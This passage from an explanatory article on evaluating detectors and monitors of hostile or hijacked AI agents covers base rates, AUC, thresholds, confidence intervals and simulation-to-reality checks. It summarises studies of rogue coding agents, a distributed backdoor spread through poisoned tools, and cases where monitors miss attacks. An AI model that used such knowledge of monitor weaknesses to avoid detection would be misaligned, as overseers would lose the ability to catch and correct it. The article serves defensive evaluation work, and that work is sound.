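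It is particularly important to report when a change reverses the ranking of two mechanisms. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on detecting words in speech, who found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because the outcome changed with the test data. The results became stable only once the database was much larger.

An average catch rate is not enough to choose a detector. The detector that flags busy agents caught 95% of colluders when the standard deviation among honest agents was one job a day, and 26% when it was two. Suppose a rival detector ignores activity and catches 60% in both markets. Averaged over the two markets, the detectors look almost equally good, but an operator should choose the first where honest agents are about equally busy and the rival where their activity varies more.

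## Reading a reported detection rate

Even if a detector's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its flags will be correct when hostile agents are rarer. A detector might catch 95% of hostile agents and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. In the market of 100 agents, 20 of them hostile, it flags 19 hostile agents and 4 honest ones, so 83% of its flags are correct. In a market of 10,000 agents with 100 hostile ones, it flags 95 hostile agents and 495 honest ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The attacker share in the second market is 1%, close to Facebook's 2014 estimate for fake accounts.

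### Precision at different attacker shares

If π is the attacker share, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

The numerator is the fraction of all agents that are both hostile and flagged, and the denominator is the fraction of all agents that are flagged. The same calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an agent is hostile by *D*/*F*, which is 19 here. If 20% of agents are attackers, the odds rise from 1:4 to 19:4. If 1% are, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99.

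The table gives the precision of two detectors that both catch 95% of hostile agents.

| Attacker share | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

When attackers are rare, reducing false alarms can improve precision (the share of alarms that are correct) far more than catching more attackers. If 1% of agents are attackers and the false-alarm rate is 5%, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases precision from 16% to 17%. Keeping the detection rate at 95% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% increases precision to 49%.

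Some papers report only precision and recall. A reader who also knows the share of attackers in the test can solve the formula for *F*, the false-alarm rate. If half of the test cases are hostile and precision and recall are both 95%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, which makes this the same detector as in the example above.

The formula assumes that *D* and *F* stay the same when the attacker share changes, but in an agent network they may not. Twenty attackers can collude to raise one another's ratings, which a lone attacker can't do, and a detector that compares each agent with the group gives different scores when the group changes. Running the simulation at several attacker shares is therefore better than extrapolating from one.

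Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in records of agents' actions. Hostile or abnormal cases made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own tests, one simple detector caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If half the sessions in the test data are hijacked, those rates give a precision of 80%, meaning that 80% of flagged sessions are hijacked. If 2% are hijacked, precision falls to 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

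The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless activity in the test. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard to tell from attacks.

### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hostile agent as more suspicious than a random honest one, so it is the same whether hostile agents make up half of the network or a thousandth. It also counts all parts of the ranking equally, although an operator acts only on the agents at the top.

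Suppose two detectors rank the agents in a market by suspicion, and 1% of the agents are hostile. The first detector ranks 80% of the hostile agents above every honest one and scatters the other 20% at random among the honest ones. The second scatters all the hostile agents at random among the most suspicious fifth of the honest ones. Both have an AUC of 0.9. But the first can catch 80% of the hostile agents without flagging any honest ones, while the second has to flag 16% of the honest agents to catch as many, so only about 5% of the agents it flags are hostile.

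In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the choice of metric changed which detector scored higher. A language model that judged each action had an AUC of 0.856, slightly above the 0.830 of a simple statistical detector. But average precision over all thresholds, calculated for an attack rate of 1%, was 0.048 for the language model and 0.098 for the simple detector.

A very high AUC does not guarantee high precision. If the suspicion scores of honest and hostile agents follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that can catch 95% of hostile agents while falsely flagging 5% of honest ones has an AUC of 0.99.

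### What a threshold needs

To set a threshold by cost, an operator needs four things: the cost of missing a hostile agent, the cost of flagging an honest one, the attacker share, and the detection and false-alarm rates at each possible threshold. Flagging an agent is worthwhile if the chance that it is hostile exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The operator should flag any agent whose chance of being hostile is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The three score bands from the market of 100 illustrate the effect of this threshold.

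| Suspicion score | Chance of being hostile at a 20% share | At a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 83% | 17% |
| Medium | 50% | 4% |
| Low | 5% | 0.2% |

If 20% of agents are attackers, the operator should flag agents with high or medium scores, but if only 1% are, it is worth flagging only those with high scores. A threshold that was right in the simulation can therefore be too low in a market with a smaller share of attackers, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

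An operator who can't estimate how much a missed attack would cost can instead choose a detection threshold based on how many false alarms staff can handle. If staff have time to clear 50 honest agents a month in a market of 10,000, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.5% a month. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends this approach because comparing detectors at their default settings mostly shows where each designer set the threshold. In the paper's own test, a language model screened 367 actions, blocked 6% of the legitimate ones and missed the only attack. A single attack is almost useless for estimating the detection rate, but an operator would notice if 6% of legitimate actions were blocked.

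Thresholds can also fail when honest agents start doing something new. Abbasi and colleagues fixed their thresholds on training data and then hid the names of all the agents' tools, as if every tool were new. The false-alarm rate of a detector that reads the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 74%. The rate stayed between 5% and 7% for a version trained with some names hidden.

The period a rate covers also matters. If a detector checks every agent once a day with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the errors are independent from day to day, it flags 26% of honest agents at least once in 30 days. At 5% a day, it flags 79% of them.

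### BARD-MARL and its best result

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests a detector of Byzantine (hostile) agents on a simulated city grid. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection and exchanges information with its neighbours. The agents are controllers that learned by trial and error, not language models. The hostile agents always show the same signal, act on inverted or noisy sensor readings, or coordinate on one signal. They make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents.

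After each run, the detector sorts the traffic situations into eight types and records how each agent moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. It also records statistics on how strongly each agent relies on its neighbours' information. An algorithm then splits the data at random and rates an agent as more suspicious if it takes fewer splits to separate that agent from the rest. The method requires no labelled examples of attackers.

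The detector's best AUC was 0.982, on a grid of 100 agents with 10 hostile ones. It reached this score both for agents stuck on one signal and for coordinated agents. The next table shows its average AUC over the three attacker shares. The last column is for a simple method that looks only for unusual sensor readings.

| Attack | Detector, 25 agents | Detector, 100 agents | Simple method, 100 agents |
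|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted readings | 0.636 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Noisy readings | 0.488 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| One fixed signal | 0.592 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Coordination | 0.607 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.727 | 0.663 |

An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would do better to plan with 0.727 than with 0.982. On a small grid, the figure to plan with is 0.581, which is not much better than guessing. On the large grid, the simple method did better against two of the four attacks.

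Murimi also made detection easier by setting the detector's threshold from the true share of attackers, so with 10 hostile agents among 100, it flagged the 10 most suspicious. When the number of flags equals the number of hostile agents, precision, recall and F1 are equal. In the coordinated attack, F1 was 0.78, so on average about 8 of the 10 flagged agents were hostile and 2 were honest.

At the same setting, the detector would still flag 10 agents if one agent in the grid were hostile, and at least 9 of those flagged would be honest. If 30 were hostile, it would miss at least 20. BlindGuard's tests had the same limitation.

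Murimi says that knowing the attacker share suits a controlled comparison, but that an operator would have to calibrate a threshold or estimate the share, which is left to future work. A correct flag is also useful only if the operator has a response that helps. Murimi reports that cutting the communication links of flagged agents did not meet the success criteria set in advance, and that it made traffic significantly worse in one condition with noisy readings.

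### The best of many conditions

Testing many conditions and reporting only the best one inflates the result, even when all the conditions are equally hard. Suppose a detector's true AUC is 0.75 in each of twelve conditions, and chance typically shifts each measurement by 0.05 in either direction. The highest of the twelve measurements will be about 0.83 on average. Rerunning that condition with new random numbers would usually give a result closer to 0.75.

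Some of the differences in *BARD-MARL* are too large and regular to be chance, since the two attacks that change behaviour most directly were easier to detect on the large grid at every level of averaging. Even when differences are real, picking the best result misleads if the choice depends on something an operator can't know. The AUCs of 0.843, 0.917 and 0.982 in the paper's abstract each come from a different version of the detector. The version that scored 0.843 was the best on the small grid against inverted readings, but on the same grid it averaged 0.364 against agents stuck on one signal, which means it tended to rank honest agents as more suspicious than hostile ones. An operator would have to choose a version before knowing the attack. Murimi draws a similar conclusion and does not claim that any version is best overall.

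*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to specify one main measure in advance, report every condition, and say where the method does not help.

### Runs, agents and seeds

If a researcher simulates the market of 100 agents 25 times, there are 2,500 agents in total but only 25 markets. If one early bad rating sets off a wave of false alarms in a market, its 80 honest agents are not 80 independent observations. Statisticians call the mistake of treating them as independent pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari gives the example of a simulated network that handles a million packets in one run, which yields only one independent observation.

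The formula for correlated votes, which *GYROval* (2026) traces to survey research, gives the number of independent agents that the 2,500 are equivalent to. With 100 agents per market, that number is about 229 if the correlation between agents in the same market is only 0.1, and about 50 if it is 0.5.

Interaction can also change the agents themselves. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of one model short private briefs and let groups of eight talk for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. The agents answered an unrelated personality questionnaire beforehand and afterwards. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait, on a five-point scale, than those of agents that had the same briefs but did not talk. The comparison counted each run of eight agents as one observation, with 8 runs that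 included conversation and 5 that did not.

That experiment supports its title less firmly than it appears to. Agents that wrote the same number of messages with no partner showed about three-quarters of the extra shift, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Much of the change may therefore come from writing a lot of text rather than from interacting with other agents. The better reason to count runs is that all the agents in a run share one history.

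The simplest remedy is to calculate one number for each run, such as its false-alarm rate, and use those numbers in the statistics. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs with different random seeds, and preferably 30. Another option is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs first and then agents within them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) does this where it has several runs. Most of its tests have only one run, so it resamples only the agents, which cannot show how much results vary between runs.

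A report should also say what each seed changed. *BARD-MARL* averages over five seeds for the random choices inside the detector. These seeds show whether the detector gives stable answers on the same data. Testing it on different traffic requires new runs, and the paper lists five traffic seeds, used "where available". In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of opinions in groups of agents, three seeds, three models and four topics give 36 combinations. Combinations with the same seed share their starting opinions and networks, and the paper says its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow as a result.

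### Intervals for small numbers of runs

The usual error bar for a proportion *p* measured in *n* runs is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in each direction. If an attack succeeds in none of 25 runs, the formula gives an error bar of zero, even though 25 runs can't establish that the attack never succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such error bars were also too narrow in less extreme cases. With 100 observations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

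The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For zero successes, the upper limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). With 25 runs this is 3.84/28.84, or about 13%, slightly higher than the one-sided limit for zero events. Berdoz and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their consensus games, with 25 runs per configuration. In some configurations with Byzantine agents, no run reached consensus, but that result is compatible with a true consensus rate of up to 13%. If a monitor catches a saboteur in 24 of 25 runs, its measured detection rate is 96%, but the Wilson interval is 80% to 99%.

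*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, based on simulations with fewer than 100 observations. Resampling the data, a common alternative, produced intervals that were too narrow in nearly every case. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is small takes many honest cases. To show with a Wilson interval that the rate is below 1%, the detector must check at least 381 independent honest cases without a false alarm. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. Its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.4%, and if 2% of sessions were attacks, up to 23% of its alarms could be false.

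### When the alarm comes

A detection rate usually counts an attacker as caught no matter when the detector flags it. Suppose 20 hostile sellers each cheat on five jobs a day. One detector catches 19 of them on day 20, and another catches 16 on day 5. The market removes each seller as soon as it is caught.

| | Detection rate | Fraudulent jobs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 3,000 |
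| Slower detector | 95% | 2,050 |
| Faster detector | 80% | 1,000 |

At first, the faster detector prevents twice as much fraud as the slower one, although it misses four times as many fraudulent sellers. Those sellers keep cheating, so after 100 days both detectors have let through the same number of fraudulent jobs. Which is better depends on how long attackers stay and whether the market can reverse the harm.

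*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures how soon alarms are raised in records of coding agents. The records are based on 127 kinds of incident, and the first step at which each rogue agent broke the rules is marked. The "early intervention rate" is the fraction of detected cases in which the first alarm came at that step or within three steps after it.

| | 847 text-matching rules | Language model as judge |
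|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 86% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 78% | 5.6% |
| Early intervention rate | 23% | 89% |
| Caught early, out of all rogue cases | 20% | 85% |
| Precision if 8.1% of cases are rogue | 9% | 60% |

An alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 24%, so the rules' timing was no better than chance. On average, the rules fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Stopping the agent then would have prevented the harm, but an operator who investigated would have found nothing wrong.

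The 60% precision is uncertain because the false-alarm rate comes from only 108 harmless cases. The judge wrongly flagged about 6 of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 2.6% to 11.6%. Precision could therefore range from 42% to 77%, even if the detection rate is exact. If only 1% of cases were rogue, the measured rates would give a precision of 15%.

How early a detector must raise an alarm depends on the attack. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied an attack in which several poisoned tools each carry one encrypted piece of a harmful program. Their detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. Its false-alarm rate was about 1% on runs without any pieces. Because an outside program assembles the pieces only after the run, an alarm at any point during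 the run could be early enough. But if an agent deletes a database in a single step, only an alarm before that step helps. *SAIGuard* (2026) objects to detectors that wait for an agent's output for this reason, and proposes simulating how an incoming message would spread before any agent acts on it.

### What published evaluations leave out

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found that most published evaluations of agent security report how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it flags legitimate behaviour. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but would be impractical because its false-alarm rate is 40%. The survey gives no count of the evaluations that omit false alarms, and one person classified all the papers. A later audit by Abbasi and colleagues covers a narrower field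 but allows a rough check. Four of its eleven evaluations list a false-alarm rate, and a fifth reports how often harmless tasks failed.

False alarms are also not the only drawback of a defence when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that a defence for an agent's memory processes all of the agent's traffic, though attacks are rare, so it tests four such defences without any attacks. It measures how they affect the accuracy of answers, how much extra text the models process, and how often the defences lock away legitimate memories.

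The table lists the numbers a report on a detector should contain. The second column gives them for the coordinated attack in *BARD-MARL* in which 10 of the 100 agents are hostile. Some entries are calculated from the published figures.

| What to report | Coordinated attack in *BARD-MARL* |
|---|---|
| Hostile and honest agents in the test | 10 and 90 |
| Detection rate | 78% |
| False-alarm rate, and the period it covers | 2.4% of honest agents per run |
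| Threshold, and how the researcher set it | The 10 most suspicious agents, from the true attacker share |
| Precision in the test | 78% |
| Precision at lower attacker shares | At most 10% with one hostile agent and the same setting |
| AUC in this condition and averaged over all conditions | 0.982 and 0.727 |
| Number of runs, and what changed between them | Five detector seeds, and up to five traffic seeds |
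| 95% interval, calculated across runs | Not in the paper's tables |
| Time from the first hostile act to the alarm | None, because the detector scores agents after the run |
| Damage before the alarm | Not measured |
| Cost when nobody is attacking | At least 10 honest agents flagged per run with the same setting |

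## Checking a simulation against a real deployment

Most inputs to a simulated agent market are guesses about real markets, such as the share of hostile agents, how many agents do any work, and whether each rating follows a job. Since early 2026, researchers have been able to check some of these guesses against public registries of AI agents, and what they found is often far from the values simulations usually assume.

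### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. An owner creates an agent's identity in one registry and can link that identity to a file describing the agent's services. Any account except those of the agent's registered owner and operators can rate the agent in another registry.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January and February 2026 until 13 May. They also downloaded the linked files and looked up transaction fees and payments made through x402, the system that supplied the data for Anduin.

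| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 4.8% | 4.8% | 56% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
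| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three chains, only about 7% of registered agents have a valid file that lists a service. Xiong and colleagues counted these files, and a listed service may not respond, although the paper's abstract calls the services "live".

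Others found similarly little activity on Ethereum. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted records up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no client feedback. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) describes early adoption there as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". But as a reader pointed out to OB-David, agents can work for one another without any of it being recorded on a blockchain. The registry therefore shows only the work that would be visible to a mechanism relying on it, not how much work agents do overall.

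### How the study flagged Sybils

A new blockchain account usually needs a little currency for fees before it can rate anyone. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent each reviewer that currency. If account A funded B and B funded C, they grouped both B and C under A. They flagged reviewers that shared a funder in this way, on one chain or across several. They left out funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which they regarded as shared infrastructure.

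This heuristic has no ground truth to check it against, so the 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% are shares of reviewers that fit a pattern, and nobody knows how many of them share an owner. The rule could flag honest reviewers because, as described, it excludes only smart contracts. For example, a currency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account.

The rule can also miss Sybils. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. This is one of the clearest patterns in the data, but the rule does not link these accounts, because their funder was a contract.

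The behaviour of some flagged groups supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They rated only 312 agents, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. This pattern suggests automation but not necessarily deception, since a company that openly tests agents by machine could leave similar records.

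RNWY, a company that scores accounts in the same ecosystem, uses a different heuristic and flagged far fewer accounts. Its *9 Wallets, 19,792 Flags* (2026) reports that only 11 of 119,799 accounts fell into its "flagged" band, while the funding rule flagged about 2,800 reviewers on Base alone. The two shares are not directly comparable, because RNWY scored every account that interacted with agents, not just reviewers. Still, a researcher would build a very different simulation depending on which count they used to set the share of attackers.

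### The price of a better score

The manipulation cost depends on how the registry combines ratings. Its built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of new ratings of 100 needed to raise the average to 90 is

*n*(90 − *m*) / 10

rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more. An agent with 100 such ratings needs 50, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. The median agent needs just one, so the median cost of manipulation is simply the fee for one rating.

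A single rating can do even more damage because the registry accepts numbers far outside the 0 to 100 range. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

These are the costs of changing the plain average, not of deceiving a careful buyer. Under the standard, users should not average over all reviewers but choose which ones to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-reputation systems needed to make this choice do not yet exist.

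### Comparison with the usual inputs

Simulations of agent networks often make 10% to 30% of agents hostile, but if the flags are even roughly right, hostile reviewers were a majority on all three chains. This matters for any mechanism that relies on an honest majority. A median rating, for example, can withstand a hostile minority, so it would do well in a test with 20% attackers. But on Base, 86.8% of rated agents had no ratings left once Xiong and colleagues removed those by flagged reviewers. If the flags are right, those agents had no honest ratings, so no way of combining their ratings could recover an honest opinion.

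Facebook's estimate of its fake accounts suggests that other networks may have a far smaller share of attackers than simulations assume. A researcher who doesn't know the share should therefore test both very low and very high shares.

A group's share of identities can also differ from its share of activity. On BNB Smart Chain, the 59% of reviewers who were flagged wrote 96% of the ratings, while on Ethereum the 74% who were flagged wrote only 41%. A simulation in which every agent rates equally often cannot reproduce either case.

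Simulated Sybils usually rate their accomplices highly, but the flagged reviewers did not always raise scores. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised an agent's average score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. A detector that looks only for inflated scores could miss much of this activity.

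Most simulated agents work, whereas most registered ones don't list a service. A detector that learns what is normal from all registered agents will mostly learn what empty registrations look like, and it may flag a working agent as an anomaly.

In simulations, a rating usually follows a job. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the type x402 uses, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Their payments may have gone to agents they did not rate. Reviewers could have paid in other ways, but a mechanism that weights ratings by recorded payments would have had very little data to use.

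The right inputs also differ between networks that use the same standard. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August. Base had about ten ratings per identity, while BNB Smart Chain had one for every 20 identities. The paper's total for BNB Smart Chain was 11,705 ratings, fewer than the 29,444 that Xiong and colleagues had counted almost three months earlier. The totals may differ because Jin and colleagues took theirs from a public index, while Xiong and colleagues read the individual events. Researchers should therefore check even simple counts against a second source.

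### Seventeen thousand owners on Moltbook

The number of agents can also be a poor guide to the number of independent parties. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes finding the database of Moltbook, the social network for agents, open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how fast someone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

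Owning 88 agents becomes a problem when a mechanism treats agents as independent voters. With no limit on registration, one person could have added 750,000 agents to the existing 1.5 million and controlled a third of the total, which is enough to break any guarantee of Byzantine agreement based on unsigned messages. A simulation that gives every agent its own owner leaves out this risk.

Many of the registered agents were also inactive. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a homepage advertising more than 2.8 million agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents that posted or commented in the first 61 days, about 6% of the advertised number. Limits on data collection may have hidden some active agents.

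Not all of the active accounts were autonomous either. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined when 9,838 agents posted, since software that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals. 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 55% posted so irregularly that Li attributed their posts to human influence. This is another heuristic, but it suggests that honest behaviour may be more erratic in a live network than in a simulation where agents run on a fixed schedule.

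### Why a live detection rate is hard to know

The operator of a live network can count the attackers its detector caught by checking the flags, but cannot count the ones it missed, so the detection rate is unknown.

Inspecting a random sample of unflagged agents can leave the detection rate very uncertain. Suppose a detector in a market of 10,000 agents has correctly flagged 80 hostile ones, and staff inspect 300 of the remaining agents and find none that are hostile. By the rule for zero events, up to 1% of the unflagged agents, or 99 agents, could still be hostile. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 100%, even if the staff recognise every hostile agent they inspect.

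A second detector allows a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one detector flags 200 agents, another flags 150, and 60 agents are on both lists. The second detector has found 60 of the first detector's 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all attackers, its 150 flags imply a total of

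200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists contain 290 different agents, so about 210 attackers would be on neither. The first detector would have caught 40% of the attackers. Chance makes the estimate of 210 uncertain by about 80 in either direction.

The estimate assumes that being on one list makes an attacker neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false because detectors miss the same attackers. Suppose the market has 1,000 attackers, and half of them work too patiently for either detector to catch them. Among the other 500, the detectors catch 40% and 30% independently. They again flag 200 and 150 agents, with 60 in common, so the estimate is still 500. The true detection rates are 20% and 15%, half of what the operator would calculate, and the operator can't discover the mistake from the two lists.

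False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each list wrongly flags 40 honest agents, and none of them appears on both lists, removing them leaves 160 and 110 names and lowers the estimate from 500 to 293. An operator should therefore check the flags before using the formula, choose detectors that rely on different evidence, and treat the result as a probable minimum if the detectors may miss the same agents.

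### Planted attackers

An operator can restore some ground truth by planting its own attackers in the live network. Because it knows which agents it planted, it can count how many the detector catches. If the detector flags 40 of 50 planted agents, its measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. The interval should be wider if the 50 agents are five groups of ten Sybils.

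Planted attackers can harm people outside the test by taking jobs from honest sellers or delivering bad work to buyers. The operator therefore needs consent, and who can give it depends on how the network is run. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks in which one organisation governs all agents, networks in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A single organisation can authorise a test on its own agents. Organisations with shared rules can make consent to tests a condition of joining. In an open environment nobody can consent for everyone, so planted agents should deal only with agents whose owners have agreed.

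Even with consent, a test should limit the damage. Planted sellers can trade only with planted or volunteer buyers, and the operator can remove their ratings afterwards. The people who run the detector shouldn't know which agents are planted, or they may tune the threshold to catch those agents.

The main limit is that the result applies only to the kinds of attacker planted. A detector that catches 80% of Sybil groups that praise one another may catch none of the sleepers that behave well for six months. The operator also can't safely divide the 80 real attackers it has caught by 0.8 and conclude that there are 100, because that assumes real attackers are as easy to catch as planted ones. Attackers that have already survived in the market are probably harder to catch.

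### When a simulator passed every trial

A more direct way to test transfer is to run the same scenario in a simulator and in reality, then compare the results. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SimVerity* with AI agents and scripted plans that control smart homes. Before using a camera as evidence, they checked that it could reliably distinguish a light that was on from one that was off. If it could not, they counted the trial as missing evidence, not as agreement.

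In the simulator, all 240 light trials passed. In the real home, the camera recorded 42 cases in which the light had not yet done what the command required when it was checked. Each of these failures lasted less than a second before the light reached the right state. In 20 trials, the home's own software also reported the wrong state when checked. Whether the simulator's result was correct therefore depended on what the researchers measured and when.

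Some of the failures were predictable. Zhan and colleagues calculated failure rates for different checks from earlier trials, then locked their predictions before testing a new combination, in which a real door sensor switched on a real lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's actual control software running with virtual devices, not from the original simulator. The table gives Brier scores for four methods. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, so lower is better.

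| Basis for the prediction | First test (3 sessions) | Second test (8 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Every pass has a 1% risk of failure | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Path through the home's devices, and delay before the check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Timing of each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Zhan and colleagues' risk profile, which also uses the type of check | 0.111 | 0.088 |

In all eleven sessions, the risk profile beat the method that ignored the type of check. In the second test, which had more stable lighting, a simple record of each device's timing did better than the risk profile. All the evidence about prediction comes from one home. At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues found no false passes in 200 trials of reported and settled states. The relays there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it, and the cameras were too slow to check for sub-second failures.

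They also tried a second simulator, which gave the same result as the first in every case where both could give one. But both marked as passes the same trials that failed in the real home, so their agreement was no evidence that a pass was correct.

A smart home resembles an agent network only in part. Both contain software that acts on possibly outdated reports, so a similar failure could occur in a market. In a simulation, every buyer might learn of a seller's ban at once, whereas real buyers with an old list could keep hiring that seller for a while. But the home had no attackers, competing owners or ratings, and camera footage could establish what had happened. The study is better evidence for comparing matched runs than for any particular failure rate in agent networks.

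### Defenders trained in simulation

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained automated defenders in a simulator, then tested them against an actual attack program in a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. The range had 37 machines running real operating systems, and simulated employees who sent emails and opened files. In each of 134 two-hour runs, the program attacked the network automatically and logged every machine it took over.

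The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They incurred a penalty for each of these actions and for every machine the attacker controlled. The table gives the average total penalty with simulated employees present. The guided attacker took the shortest route to a payroll machine, and the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Cost against the guided attacker | Cost against the exploring attacker |
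|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Follows a rule and acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with some wrong alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing was better than using any automated defender. The defender trained with accurate alerts stopped more of the attack and cut the damage from 2,883 to 1,435, but its own shutdowns caused another 11,770. Counting only prevented attacks would have ranked this defender above doing nothing.

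The ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of harm. Attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the defender trained with some wrong alerts to do better than doing nothing against the guided attacker. With the existing weights, it already did better than doing nothing against the exploring attacker, although its results varied widely between runs. Total harm was low against both attackers when human operators defended, but there were only five operators.

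False alerts explain much of the trouble. In training, each type of alert was wrong at most 1% of the time. In the range, Nyberg and colleagues measured a false-alert rate of 1.7% without simulated employees and 3.3% with them. Against the guided attacker, adding the employees raised the better trained defender's penalty by about 80%. Hicks and colleagues count this mismatch as part of the "modelling gap", which covers what a defender sees, what it can do, how its decisions fit real time and how the researcher scores it. They treat differences in the simulated machines, users and attackers as a separate "virtualisation gap", so copying every machine exactly would not correct a wrong assumption about alerts.

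The range also had differences of the second kind. By mistake, the machine where the attack began had no monitoring software, so the defenders couldn't see what happened on it or shut it down. In the simulator, they could block the attacker completely.

In some early rounds, the attack tool malfunctioned and damage was low, which Nyberg and colleagues at first attributed to the defenders. They discovered the problem only when the defender that does nothing also did very well. After that, they started each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attacker could still succeed.

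This study is closer to an agent network than the smart home is, because it included an attacker and ordinary activity that caused false alarms. But one organisation controlled all the machines, and the attacker had no reputation to build and no accomplices among the users. The range was a replica with simulated employees, so comparing the simpler simulation with it could reveal faults in that simulation, but not how well the defenders would perform in a working company.

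### From simulation to enforcement

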